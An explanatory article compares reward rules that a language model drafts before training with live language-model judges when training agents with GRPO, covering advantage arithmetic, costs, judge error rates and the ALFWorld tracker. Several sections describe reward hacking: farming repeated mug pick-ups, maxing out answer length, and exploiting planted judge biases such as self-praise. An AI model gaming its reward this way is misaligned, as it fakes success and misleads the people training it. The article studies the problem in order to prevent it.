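# Training AI agents on reward rules that a language model drafted in advance, with no judge during training

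## How a reward can be written before training and applied without a judge

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a number, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behavior more likely. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traces the large-scale use of this method on language models to InstructGPT in 2022. Developers have since applied it to mathematics, programming and agents, which are models that act through a browser, a command line or other tools.

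The reward, a number that scores each attempt, can come from people, a second neural network, or an ordinary program that calculates it from what happened. For a long time engineers wrote such programs by hand. Now a language model can draft one before training starts and is not needed afterward. The program is deterministic, so the same attempt always gets the same score, and it takes very little compute to run. It rewards exactly what its code specifies, which may not be what the designer wanted.

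The policy is the model being trained, which chooses the next action based on what has happened so far. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task by the policy. The reward is the number given to a rollout or to a single step in it.

In a simulated kitchen, the task might be to put a mug in the sink. The simulator outputs a description of the room, the policy responds with a command such as "take mug from countertop", and the simulator returns the result. This repeats until the mug is in the sink or the steps run out. A simple rule set might give +3 if the mug ends up in the sink and +1 when the policy picks it up. The +3 is the terminal reward, given for the final outcome. The +1 is a shaping term, an extra reward or penalty for an intermediate step, and it helps a policy that rarely reaches the final outcome. *From History to State* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses values of this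 size for household tasks, together with penalties such as −0.3 for an invalid command and −0.01 for every step.

### From scores to updates

A reward of 4 is neither good nor bad until there is something to compare it with. Some algorithms train a second network to predict how much reward to expect. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, compares attempts with one another instead. The policy makes several rollouts of the same task and the scoring procedure gives each a reward. The algorithm then subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread. The result for rollout *i* in a group of *G* is its advantage:

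$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training makes the actions in a rollout more likely if the rollout's advantage is positive and less likely if the advantage is negative. Here are four rollouts of the mug task under three versions of the rules.

| Rollout | Reward (pick-up +1, success +3) | Advantage | Advantage with both terms ×10 | Advantage with pick-up +6, success +3 |
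|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puts the mug in the sink | 4 | +1.67 | +1.67 | +1.15 |
| Picks up the mug, never reaches the sink | 1 | −0.33 | −0.33 | +0.23 |
| Picks up the mug, drops it elsewhere | 1 | −0.33 | −0.33 | +0.23 |
| Never finds the mug | 0 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.61 |

Multiplying every reward by ten also multiplies the mean and the standard deviation by ten, so the factor cancels. Adding a constant to every reward raises the mean by the same amount, so subtracting the mean removes it. *ViRA* (2026) states the general result that the advantages in a group stay the same under any change of the form α*r* + β with α above zero. Whether success is worth 3 or 300 therefore makes no difference to the advantages, as long as all the other rewards scale by the same factor.

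"Everything" includes any score that the environment supplies and any penalty that the training recipe subtracts inside the reward. The algorithm also has to divide by the standard deviation, which some relatives of GRPO do not do. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, distinguish three popular methods by how they use it: GRPO divides by it, Dr. GRPO leaves the division out, and DAPO discards groups in which it is zero. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues for leaving the division out because it puts extra weight on tasks that the policy almost always solves or almost always fails. Without the division, the scale of the rewards matters again, as Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) show in *GDPO* with groups of two rollouts. The reward pairs (0, 1) and (0, 2) produce identical advantages under GRPO, but they produce (−0.5, 0.5)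 and (−1, 1) when the division is left out.

Ratios between terms matter in either case. In the last column of the table, the pick-up is worth twice as much as success, and the two rollouts that stopped halfway now have positive advantages, so training would reinforce them. Changing a ratio can even reverse which of two rollouts scores higher, as *MO-GRPO* (2025) proves for GRPO in general. Suppose one rollout puts the mug in the sink but issues five invalid commands on the way, while another fails without issuing any. Counting only the +3 for success and a penalty of 0.3 per invalid command, the first scores 1.5 and the second 0. If the penalty alone is tripled, the first scores −1.5, and training would favor the failed rollout.

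Even a tiny reward term can determine the advantages in a group if nothing else in the reward varies. If all four rollouts put the mug in the sink but one takes an extra step, at a penalty of 0.01, that rollout's advantage is −√3, about −1.73, and the other three get +0.58. A penalty of 0.0001 would give practically the same numbers. *ViRA* calculates that in a group of twelve, the odd one out gets −3.32, far below the −1 that a wrong answer gets when half the answers are right. A tiny term can have the same effect when every rollout fails. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes shaping terms that stay small in the total reward but dominate the advantage.

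Rewards for agents are more complicated because they arrive step by step. For each step, Xie and colleagues add up the rewards from that step to the end of the rollout, discounting later ones by a factor of 0.98 per step. They then normalise these sums across all the steps of four rollouts together. The size of the advantages depends on what is pooled. With four whole rollouts, no advantage can exceed 1.73 in size, but *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* reports values of 5 to 9 in a set-up that pooled up to 200 individual steps. Anyone setting the size of a shaping term therefore needs to know which pool the training software uses.

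One remedy, which *GDPO* and *MO-GRPO* both propose, is to normalise each term separately before adding them up. The raw size of a term then has no effect, and the designer sets priorities through explicit weights. However, Liu and colleagues found that a policy often concentrates on a much easier term whatever its weight. They had more success when they counted the easy term only once the harder one had reached a threshold. In the kitchen example, a bonus for short rollouts would count only if the mug was in the sink.

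### Three ways to score the mug task

The arithmetic is the same wherever the rewards come from. *DeepSeekMath* used a learned reward model, a neural network trained to score outputs. To build one for the kitchen, people or a language model would read pairs of rollouts and mark the better of each pair, and the network would be trained to give the preferred one a higher score. It would then score every new rollout while the agent trained. Such a network is usually built from a language model, and the one in *DeepSeekMath* started from a model with seven billion parameters.

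A live judge is a language model that needs no extra training for the job. It receives the transcript of a rollout and an instruction, such as to decide whether the mug ended up in the sink and answer with a score. The training software calls it for every rollout, thousands of times in a run.

A language model writes fixed reward rules before training begins. It reads a description of the task and the available facts, then writes conditions and the reward for each. For example, a rule might add 1 if the policy was not holding the mug before a command and is holding it afterward. Xie and colleagues had GPT-5.5 draft such rules for household and shopping agents, checked the drafts by hand and implemented them as code. A deterministic program called a tracker supplies the facts. It follows the commands and the simulator's replies and records, among other things, what the policy is holding. The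 policy is the only language model that runs during training.

Fixed rules can use only information that code can read, such as a text simulator's report that the mug is in the sink. No such report is available in a real kitchen. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of scoring methods for robots, notes that true-or-false tests on the final state are confined to simulation because they need an object's exact position, which a camera can only estimate.

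### Rules that a language model still applies

A method called "rule-based" can still use a judge during training. Yang and colleagues divide rewards into learned models, rule-based functions and language-model judges. They classify AutoRule (Wang and Xiong, 2025) as rule-based, although it uses a language model to check the rules throughout training.

AutoRule begins much as a drafting method would. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 receives pairs of chatbot answers with a mark for the preferred one, explains the preference step by step, extracts general rules from its explanations and merges the duplicates, which shrinks the list to one or two per cent of its original length. The rules that remain are sentences in English about what a good answer looks like. Code cannot apply them, so during training a smaller model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, takes each answer and each rule and replies yes or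 no. The share of satisfied rules, multiplied by 10 and reduced by 7.5, joins the score of a learned reward model. (By the arithmetic above, the 7.5 cancels within each group. The 10 does not, since it sets the ratio between the rules and the reward model.)

Wang and Xiong also measured how stable the yes-or-no verdicts are. They asked the verifier the same questions 100 times at temperature 1.0, a common setting for sampling randomness. The more frequent answer made up 83.6% of replies on one dataset and 82.5% on another. They interpret this as high consistency, but the figures are modest given that the minimum possible is 50%. A lower temperature would have raised them. A deterministic program scores 100% whether or not its verdicts are right.

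OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards divide the labour differently. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, had people write the rules, which concern how a chatbot should refuse or accept delicate requests. The rules rest on propositions such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response contains judgmental language". During training a grader, again a language model, estimates the probability that each proposition is true of an answer. A weighted sum of these probabilities joins the score of a learned reward model:

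$$R_{\mathrm{total}} = R_{\mathrm{reward\ model}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

Here φ<sub>i</sub> is usually the grader's probability that one proposition is true, and the weights w<sub>i</sub> come from a quick fit on example answers before training. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* calls the grader "a fixed language model", meaning only that its parameters do not change. The quality of the reward still depends on which model does the grading. On 518 answers that the researchers had labelled by hand, the smallest grader averaged about 44% accuracy and the largest about 94%.

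Both methods still use a model as a judge during training, and for good reason. No one has code that reliably detects whether a response is "judgmental", and Mu and colleagues got a better balance between safety and needless refusal with a model in the loop than with human-labelled data. A method works without a judge only if its reward rules would still produce scores with every model except the policy switched off.

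| Method | Before training | During training |
|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | A network learns from comparisons | The network scores every rollout |
| Live judge | Someone writes the judge's instructions | A language model scores every rollout |
| AutoRule | A language model extracts rules from preferences | A language model checks every rule; a reward model adds its score |
| OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards | People write rules; a fit sets the weights | A language model grades every proposition; a reward model adds its score |
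| Fixed reward rules | A language model drafts rules; people may check them | Code alone computes the reward |

### Where the method comes from

Engineers wrote reward code before language models existed, and they have always found it difficult. *EUREKA* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said they design rewards by trial and error, and 89% called the results sub-optimal. In 2023, robotics researchers began using language models for part of this work. The earliest systems restricted what the model could write. *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an approach in which the model fills in the parameters of a template. Eureka used GPT-4 to write whole reward programs for simulated robots without a template, and Text2Reward generated reward code from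 plain-language descriptions.

According to Wang and Xiong, DeepSeek-R1's developers scored answers with rules for accuracy and format instead of a neural reward model, to limit cheating. A rule that checks a mathematical answer is short enough to write by hand. Household and shopping tasks have many intermediate steps, each of which might deserve a reward or a penalty, and by 2026 Xie and colleagues were using a language model to draft the rules for agents that do such tasks.

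### How the rules and the task come apart

A specification error is any difference between what the rules reward and what the designer wanted. Suppose the mug rules give +1 every time the policy picks up the mug, but the designer meant to reward only the first pickup. The error exists as soon as someone writes the rule, but it may do no harm until a rollout picks up the mug twice.

In reward hacking, the policy raises its measured reward by exploiting such an error instead of doing the task. With a limit of 30 steps, a policy that stands next to the mug can pick it up and put it down 15 times, for a total of 14.7 after step costs. A rollout that does the task in six steps earns 3.94. GRPO will reinforce the first, because nothing in the formula refers to the sink. Yang and colleagues cite a well-known case from a boat-racing game, in which the agent kept circling a small area to collect the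 same items and never finished the race.

A false positive is a failed attempt that the rules reward. If the success rule looks for the command "put mug in sink" but doesn't check the simulator's reply, a policy that issues the command with empty hands gets +3 even though the sink stays empty. A false negative is a successful attempt that the rules reject. The kitchen may hold two mugs, and a rule that tests for "mug 1" gives nothing to a policy that puts mug 2 in the sink. If two of the four rollouts in a group succeed but the rules reward only one, and no shaping term applies, the rewards are 3, 0, 0 and 0. The rejected success then gets an advantage of −0.58, the same as the two failures, so training makes it less likely.

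Shaping terms can help a policy learn, but they can also encourage reward hacking. With a terminal reward alone, if no rollout in a group gets the mug into the sink, all four rewards are equal and all four advantages are zero, so the policy learns nothing from that group. The +1 for picking up the mug gives the policy a difference in reward to learn from, but it also rewarded the 15 pick-ups. Yang and colleagues conclude that every added shaping term gives the policy something else to exploit, and that designers should work on shaping and resistance to hacking together.

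## Choosing between fixed rules and a live judge

In the mug task, either code or a language model could score the rollouts, because the simulator reports where everything is. At small scale, cost is a weak reason to choose code, though it is the usual one. The errors each method makes, or the need to repeat a run exactly, may matter more.

### What each option costs

The bill for a live judge is a product of six numbers:

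$$C_{\mathrm{judge}} = N \cdot G \cdot T \cdot K \cdot n \cdot p$$

*N* is the number of tasks, *G* the number of rollouts per task, *T* the number of judged steps per rollout, and *K* the number of criteria that the judge checks in separate calls. Each call contains *n* tokens (words or pieces of words) at an average price of *p* per token. If the judge reads only the finished rollout, *T* is 1. The cost of fixed rules has a different form:

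$$C_{\mathrm{rules}} = F\,(d + h)$$

Here *F* is the number of rule sets, *d* is the cost of drafting one, and *h* is the cost of checking one. The number of rollouts does not appear because running the code costs almost nothing.

An example run might have five families of household tasks, with 200 games per family, four rollouts per game and at most 30 steps per rollout. One pass through the games produces 4,000 rollouts and up to 120,000 steps. To judge a step, a model usually has to read what happened before it. If every step adds 100 tokens to the transcript, the average call contains 1,550 tokens of transcript, and the instructions might bring that to 2,000. Judging every step on one criterion then takes 240 million tokens, which costs $240 at $1 per million. Judging three criteria in separate calls would triple the cost. Judging only the finished rollouts would take about 14 million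 tokens per criterion, or $14 at the same price.

Token prices differ widely between models, so what researchers have actually spent is a useful guide to the cost of a live judge. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, describe open-source software that has language models score text against a list of criteria. In one experiment, they trained a four-billion-parameter model to follow complex instructions, with Gemini-3-Flash judging its answers. The judge calls for 50 training steps cost about $12. Each step updated the policy once, after 256 answers, so the judge scored about 12,800 answers, on an average of 7.4 criteria each, for less than a tenth of a cent per answer. Reward code could save at most about $12 on a run of that size.

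Other judges cost more. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) spent about $2.43 to have GPT-4o check 500 answers to science questions on about 7.5 criteria each. In *Codifying the Judge*, Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026) estimate that GPT-4, an older and more expensive model, costs $364 for 20,000 comparisons between two answers. The table applies these unit costs to the household run. The texts in these studies differ in length from a household transcript, so the totals are only order-of-magnitude estimates.

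| Basis of the estimate | Cost per judgment | 4,000 finished rollouts | 120,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and Callison-Burch: Gemini-3-Flash, 7.4 criteria | $0.0009 | $4 | $110 |
| Xie, Zhao and colleagues: GPT-4o, 7.5 criteria | $0.005 | $19 | $580 |
| Huang and colleagues: GPT-4, one comparison | $0.018 | $73 | $2,200 |

Huang and colleagues put the cost of drafting 80 scoring programs at $7.21, about nine cents each, so rule sets for five task families should cost no more than a few dollars to draft, even if they are much longer. Checking them costs more. If an engineer who costs $100 an hour spends two hours on each rule set, the total is $1,000, more than a single pass with either of the two cheaper judges. The rules pay off when training goes through the games many times, or when someone repeats the run with other settings. They break even after about nine passes against a judge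 that costs $110 per pass, and during the second pass against one that costs $580. Someone also has to check the judge's instructions, so the rules break even sooner than this.

Code also makes it easier to rescore stored rollouts when the criteria change. A judge must reread every rollout, whereas an edited program can rescore them all locally with very little compute.

### Programs that replace a judge

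Huang and colleagues compared programs with judges at deciding which of two chatbot answers is better, a harder task than finding a mug. Code cannot directly check whether an answer is good, so the programs in their system, PAJAMA, have to rely on indirect signs such as the overlap between question and answer, sentence length, hedging words, or the number of specific names and dates.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 80 Python programs for each dataset. Each program takes a question and one answer and returns a score. The drafting prompt named one of ten criteria, for example relevance, logical coherence or density of evidence, and showed ten pairs of answers with the correct verdicts. A text comparison then removed programs that closely resembled earlier ones. On one dataset, JudgeLM, leaving out the criteria made the programs repetitive and reduced accuracy from 81% to 67%.

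The programs use different scales, so PAJAMA rescales the scores of each one to run from 0 to 1. For program *j* and a pair of answers *i*, it subtracts the second answer's score from the first's and turns the difference *d* into a verdict:

$$v_{ij} = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } d_{ij} > \tau_j \\ -1 & \text{if } d_{ij} < -\tau_j \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A verdict of +1 favors the first answer, −1 favors the second, and 0 means the difference is too small to count. The researchers set each program's threshold τ by trying values from 0 to 0.14 on up to 500 labelled pairs and keeping the most accurate. They discarded programs that did worse than chance and kept the best 8 to 21 of the rest, depending on the dataset.

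A statistical model then combines the verdicts. It estimates each program's accuracy from the pattern of agreements and disagreements, gives more weight to the more accurate programs, and calculates the probability that the first answer is better. In a separate test with randomly chosen programs, a single program agreed with the labels 62% of the time, while twenty combined agreed 71% of the time. Increasing the number from twenty to fifty added almost nothing.

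Across five datasets, the selected programs agreed with the preference labels on 78.1% of pairs, compared with 85.7% for GPT-5 with thinking and 87.7% for GPT-4.1. The programs trailed GPT-5 by 14 and 8 points on the two datasets whose labels came from GPT-4, but they led GPT-5 by 72% to 68% on MultiPref, where the label is the majority view of four people. The researchers had removed ties and pairs on which people strongly disagreed, so the programs and the models would probably all do worse on unfiltered data.

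The programs processed 439 pairs a second on an ordinary processor, 47 times as fast as OLMo-2-13B, a 13-billion-parameter language model with similar accuracy, ran on a single graphics card. But OLMo-2-13B is slow for its accuracy. Gemma-4-E2B, a much smaller model, matched the programs' accuracy at about a tenth of their speed. Gemma-3-4B was six points more accurate than the programs at about a fifteenth of their speed, so it is an alternative on the same card for anyone who can accept 30 judgments a second.

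PAJAMA can also pass difficult pairs to a language model, for example when the combined probability is close to 50%. With OLMo-2-7B as the fallback judge, sending it about a third of the pairs raised accuracy to 80%. Using the judge for every pair gave 75% accuracy at about a third of the speed. A strong judge benefits less. Gemma-3-12B alone reached 87%, and using programs for 58% of the pairs lowered accuracy to 85% but more than doubled the speed.

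The researchers tested the programs as evaluators and as a source of training labels. To test the labels, they used programs to label 20,000 pairs and trained a reward model with three billion parameters on them. On held-out pairs from the same dataset, Prometheus, this model scored 92%, against 97% for a model trained on GPT-4's labels. On RewardBench, a broader test of choosing the better of two answers, the model trained on the programs' labels scored 56% and the one trained on GPT-4's labels scored 52%, but guessing would give 50%. *Time To Impeach LLM-as-a-Judge* (Huang, Vishwakarma and Sala, 2025) describes an earlier version of the system, which used 52 programs that GPT-4o had written for about five cents. Reward models trained on those programs' labels scored 10 and 11 points lower on two datasets than models trained on a judge's labels.

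Neither study trained a policy directly on the programs' scores, so it is unclear how well the programs would work in reinforcement learning, where the policy's answers change in response to the reward. In one of the 2026 experiments, researchers took pairs of equally good answers and added headings, bullet points and emojis to one of them. This changed the programs' verdict in 23% of cases, a higher rate than for any of the nine language models tested. Some programs gave bonuses for numbered lists and bullets, and training on such a score could fill a policy's answers with them. A coding agent removed the bonuses, which cut the changed verdicts to 14%, although the decorated answer still won about half the time. An engineer can at least find and edit such a bonus in a program.

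### A small, cheap judge

If a judge is too expensive, a smaller one may be enough. Xie, Zhao and colleagues tested this with the 1.7-billion-parameter model Qwen3-1.7B. It gave poor replies when asked whether an answer met a criterion, but its internal activity contained better information than its replies. They left the model unchanged and trained a simple linear classifier, called a probe, to predict GPT-4o's verdict from the model's internal state at the last token of the prompt. On science questions, the probe reached a macro-F1 score of 0.835 (an accuracy measure on which 1 is perfect and both possible verdicts count equally), compared with 0.443 for the model's written verdicts.

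The probe then supplied the reward in GRPO. It estimates the probability that an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is a weighted average of these probabilities. The policy, Qwen3-4B-Base, improved from 0.232 to 0.643 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.594 when the reward came from the written verdicts of an eight-billion-parameter model. The test favored the probe somewhat, because GPT-4o did the final scoring and the probe had learned from GPT-4o's labels. However, members of the research team who compared answers without knowing their source preferred the probe-trained policy to the untrained one in 72 of 100 cases.

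Larger probes matched GPT-4o's labels slightly better but trained worse policies, which scored 0.588 with the four-billion-parameter model and 0.506 with the eight-billion-parameter one. Xie, Zhao and colleagues suggest that the larger probes gave many rollouts scores near the limit of the scale, leaving GRPO only small differences between scores within a group to learn from.

The probe used 2.33 hours of judging time, compared with 24.98 hours for the larger judge. The whole run took only about a fifth less time with the probe (8 hours and 52 minutes instead of 11 hours and 12 minutes), because many judge calls ran in parallel and the rest of training took just as long. Replacing the probe with fixed rules would have saved at most another 2.3 hours. That is still a gain for a task that code can score reliably, but it would hardly justify using rules that may score the task poorly.

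### How live judges go wrong

A judge's mistakes make the reward wrong, just as a faulty rule does. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) measured how often judges misjudge a single criterion. Their test set, RuVerBench, contains 2,458 pairs of a criterion and a long output, and humans labeled whether each output meets its criterion. Some outputs are research reports of about 7,000 tokens, and others are records of a coding agent's work that average 49,000 tokens.

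The results are in balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct verdicts on criteria the output meets and the share on criteria it fails, so guessing gives 50%. The best judge of research reports, Gemini-3.1 Pro Preview, scored 94.7%, and the best judge of coding records, GPT-5.4, scored 89.4%. Human annotators, measured against the final labels, scored 94.5% on reports and 90.5% on coding records. The best models available in May 2026 were about as reliable as people. Cheaper models fell behind on the longer texts, and Qwen3.5-9B scored 88% on reports but only 72% on coding records.

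Small error rates add up when a judge scores every step. A judge that is wrong once in twenty verdicts would make 1.5 mistakes on average in a 30-step rollout. The judge's error rate may be lower on household transcripts because they are much shorter than coding records, but this would need to be checked.

A developer can save money by putting several criteria into one call, which reduces *K* in the cost formula. But on coding records, every model that Peng and colleagues tested lost accuracy once a call contained four or five criteria, often by ten points or more. Taking the majority of several verdicts improves accuracy, but most of the benefit comes from the first three to five, and each verdict requires another call. Voting cannot remove a mistake that the same judge makes every time, but different judges make mostly different mistakes. Among three leading models, the sets of wrong verdicts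 overlapped by only 16% on reports and 21% on coding records.

These differences affect the policy. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same base model with the same criteria and five different judges. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, the trained policies scored between 0.296 and 0.339, compared with 0.257 for the untrained model. The gap between the best and worst judges (0.043) was about as large as the gain from training with the worst judge (0.039). On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, scores ranged from 0.345 to 0.406. DeepSeek-V3.1 was nearly the best judge for medicine but the worst for science, so a judge that works well in one field may do badly in another. The science scores are averages over five training seeds. The published intervals for HealthBench come from resampling, so they don't show how much scores would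 vary between training runs.

Two judges can do better than one, but simply averaging their rewards did not beat the better judge alone. Averaging Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1 gave 0.307 on HealthBench, between the 0.296 and 0.338 they achieved separately. The researchers then took the rollouts on which the two judges strongly disagreed and gave them the mean reward of the others in their group, which makes their advantage zero. This raised the score to 0.347, and a version that also gave more weight to the more confident judge reached 0.364 with a different pair. All of these methods require running a second judge on every rollout.

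Training can also exploit a judge's preferences. With gpt-oss-120b as the judge, 97% of the policy's answers reached the limit of 4,000 characters, up from 4% before training. To study such cases under control, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in a judge:

$$J_{\mathrm{biased}} = J_{\mathrm{clean}} + 0.5\,b$$

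Here *b* is 1 if the answer has a certain irrelevant feature, such as particular words or self-praise, and 0 otherwise. The researchers trained the policy only on the combined reward but also tracked the clean part. They tested four biases on each of two datasets. In six of the eight settings, the policy learned to collect the bonus while the clean score stagnated or fell, starting between training steps 68 and 478. This happened earlier when the feature was already common in good answers. One policy, trained on medical questions with a bonus for self-praise, dropped from 42.8 to 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with a score of 47.4 after training without the planted bias.

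The experiment shows the effect of a judge bias of this size, but not how common such biases are in ordinary judges. The result also applies to fixed rules, because a badly chosen shaping term could add the same bonus of 0.5 for an irrelevant feature.

Whether training appears to have worked may also depend on the judge. In the $12 experiment, Rao and Callison-Burch compared two judges' scores using the best of ten checkpoints. By training step 45, the validation score had fallen to 0.629, from 0.756 at the start. At the chosen checkpoint, the average score on validation prompts had risen by 0.039 when the training judge graded the answers. When another model, GPT-5.4-mini, graded freshly generated answers, the increase was 0.023, too small to distinguish from chance. A policy trained on fixed rules needs an independent test for the same reason.

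### Repeating the scores and repeating the draft

Once the rules are code, anyone can recompute the same scores later, even if a company withdraws the model that wrote the rules, as long as the tracker and simulator have not changed. A run that depends on a hosted judge is harder to repeat because it needs the same version of that judge. A judge with downloadable weights, such as the Qwen3-1.7B probe, avoids this problem but still requires running a model.

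Fixed rules remove the live judge as a source of variation, but training is still random. The policy samples its actions, so two runs with identical rules can end with different policies.

Fixed rules also vary from draft to draft. Two rule sets drafted by a language model for the same request may reward different things, and this can matter far more than the randomness of training. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measured this variation on DoorKey-8×8, a small grid world in which an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agent is a small neural network trained with PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a common reinforcement learning method. It succeeded only 2.3% of the time when rewarded just for reaching the goal, so success depended almost entirely on the additional rewards, called shaping terms.

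They used five drafted rewards and five training seeds, which are the numbers that fix the random choices in a run. Each draft was paired with every seed, for 25 combinations. A standard way to describe the result of draft *i* with seed *j* is:

$$y_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + e_{ij}$$

The success rate *y* is the overall mean μ plus an effect of the draft, an effect of the seed and a remainder. If the same draft does well with all five seeds and another does badly with all five, the draft explains the difference. If success depends on the seed whatever the draft, training randomness explains it. The share of variance due to the draft is:

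$$\frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

On DoorKey-8×8 this share was 96%. A simpler estimate, varying one factor at a time, was consistent with this. Success rates had a standard deviation of 47.5 percentage points across drafts and 0.3 points across seeds. A standard deviation on a scale from 0 to 100 cannot be much above 50, so some drafts must have led to success almost every time and others almost never.

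The reported 95% interval runs from 66% to 100% because there were only five drafts. It would be narrow with 25 independent drafts. Wang, Tang and colleagues obtained the interval by bootstrapping, which repeats the calculation on random resamples of the data. Suppose that two of the five drafts were bad. A resample of five drafts would miss both of them about 8% of the time, and the drafts in it would then look much alike. Solving this problem requires more drafts rather than more seeds.

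The figure also applies to only one task. The main drafting model was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a stronger one might produce more consistent drafts. On representative tasks with continuous movement, such as controlling a simulated robot, training randomness and the unexplained remainder had larger estimated shares of the variation than the draft. Still, the DoorKey result means that a developer who tests one draft with many seeds learns how reliable that draft is, but not how reliable the drafting method is. Finding out whether a language model can write good rewards for a task requires training with several drafts.

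PAJAMA's programs also varied between drafts. The standard deviation of average accuracy across trials was 4.6 points with one randomly picked program and 0.6 points with fifty. Averaging many drafts may therefore make drafted rewards more predictable, although neither study tried this in reinforcement learning.

Live judges also need written instructions, and the wording can change their accuracy. Peng and colleagues compared their standard prompt with a stricter one on coding records. The stricter prompt raised one model's accuracy by 11.8 points and lowered another's by 9.2. A training run with a live judge can therefore vary with the wording of the judge's instructions and with its verdicts, in addition to the randomness of training.

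### When to use which

Fixed rules suit tasks in which a simulator, a database or a test program reports the relevant facts. The case for them is stronger when each rule set scores many rollouts and when others need to reproduce the scores exactly. A household simulator with 200 games per family meets these conditions. Someone also needs to be able to check the rules, since a bad draft can reward the wrong behavior in every rollout. The next sections describe how this happens and how to catch it.

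The first question is whether the task needs shaping terms at all. On DoorKey-5×5, a smaller version of the grid world, Wang, Tang and colleagues found that the agent succeeded 99.8% of the time with the goal reward alone. With a reward the language model drafted in a single attempt, the average success rate fell to 85.3%. If the policy already succeeds in some of its rollouts, a rule for the final outcome may be enough, and it is far easier to check than a list of bonuses for intermediate steps.

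A live judge is the better choice when quality depends on meaning that code cannot assess, such as the tone of a refusal or the soundness of an argument. It also makes sense for a short experiment, where the judge costs less than the labor of writing and checking rules, and when nearly every task would need its own rule set, because *F* then grows with the number of tasks. Before a long run, the developer should compare the judge with human labels on rollouts from the task itself. If the judge is too expensive, a small local one is worth trying before crude text rules.

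Many tasks contain both kinds of requirement. If an agent buys a product and writes a message to the seller, code could check the order and reward the purchase, while a judge scores the message. The judge then runs once per rollout instead of at every step, which cuts the number of judged items in the household example from 120,000 to 4,000. Rules can also limit the effect of a judge's weaknesses. When Liu, Harrington and colleagues added a length penalty to the reward from GPT-4o-mini, the average answer shrank from 3,869 to 1,815 characters, and the score on a subset of HealthBench rose slightly, from 0.296 to 0.314.

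A judge can be useful even if its scores never enter the reward. A developer could train on fixed rules and have a judge check a small sample of rollouts for any that earned a high reward without succeeding at the task. At the unit costs in the table, checking 200 rollouts would cost about $0.20 to $4. The judge's occasional errors do less harm here than they would in the reward, because a person can examine the rollouts it flags and training does not push the policy to raise the judge's scores.

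## Drafting the rules, step by step

Xie and colleagues published the prompt for their drafting model, the finished rules with their values, and the result of a training run without the shaping terms. They wanted personal assistants that run on the owner's computer, because an assistant that depends on a company's servers has to send private emails and files to them. Models small enough to run there are less reliable, so the researchers tried to compensate by training them on recurring kinds of task.

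Three text simulators stood in for such tasks. ALFWorld contains household tasks like the mug task. In WebShop, an agent searches an online shop for a product that matches a request, selects options such as color and size, and buys it. SciWorld simulates a science laboratory where an agent handles objects and instruments, runs experiments and reports the answers.

### Choosing the task family

A rule set has to fit every task it scores, so the designer first decides which tasks belong together. Xie and colleagues group tasks that share a simulator, a set of commands and a sequence of subgoals. Putting a mug in the sink and putting a book on the shelf differ only in the object and the destination, so the same rules can score both. Heating an egg before putting it on the table adds a subgoal, so that task belongs to a different group.

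*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) lists six types of ALFWorld task: placing an object, examining one under a light, cleaning and placing one, heating and placing one, cooling and placing one, and placing two objects. Xie and colleagues made each of the first five a family. They left out the sixth because placing two objects only repeats the procedure for placing one, and at test time they ran the single-object policy twice. They treated all of WebShop as one family, since every purchase follows the same procedure, and took nine families for SciWorld from an existing benchmark.

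Writing rules for a wide family of tasks spreads the work of drafting and checking over more rollouts, but a narrower family allows more specific rules. In SciWorld, for example, some rules reward planting and watering seeds and others reward connecting the parts of a circuit, and neither kind would make sense in the other's family.

Imitating recorded solutions had already brought the policy close to its ceiling in five of the nine SciWorld families, so the researchers used reinforcement learning only on the other four. Those four had just 10 to 56 training variants each.

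### Defining the tracker's fields

Next, the designer decides which facts the tracker records. The tracker updates its record after every command:

$$m_t = \mathrm{Update}(m_{t-1},\ a_{t-1},\ o_t)$$

Here *m* is the record, *a* is the policy's last command, and *o* is the simulator's latest output. The update is ordinary code that searches the text for objects, places and results. Xie and colleagues defined the record's fields by hand. The table lists the fields for placing an object and their contents just after the policy picks up the mug.

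| Field | What it records | In the mug task |
|---|---|---|
| target_object | The object to move | mug |
| destination | Where the object has to go | sink |
| holding | What the agent is holding | mug |
| checked_locations | Places the agent has visited | countertop |
| searched_containers | Containers the agent has opened | none |
| current_subgoal | find_object, take_object, reach_dest, place_object or done | reach_dest |

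The last field divides the task into phases. The subgoal changes from find_object to take_object when the mug comes into view, to reach_dest when the agent is holding it, to place_object when the agent arrives at the sink, and to done when the mug is in the sink.

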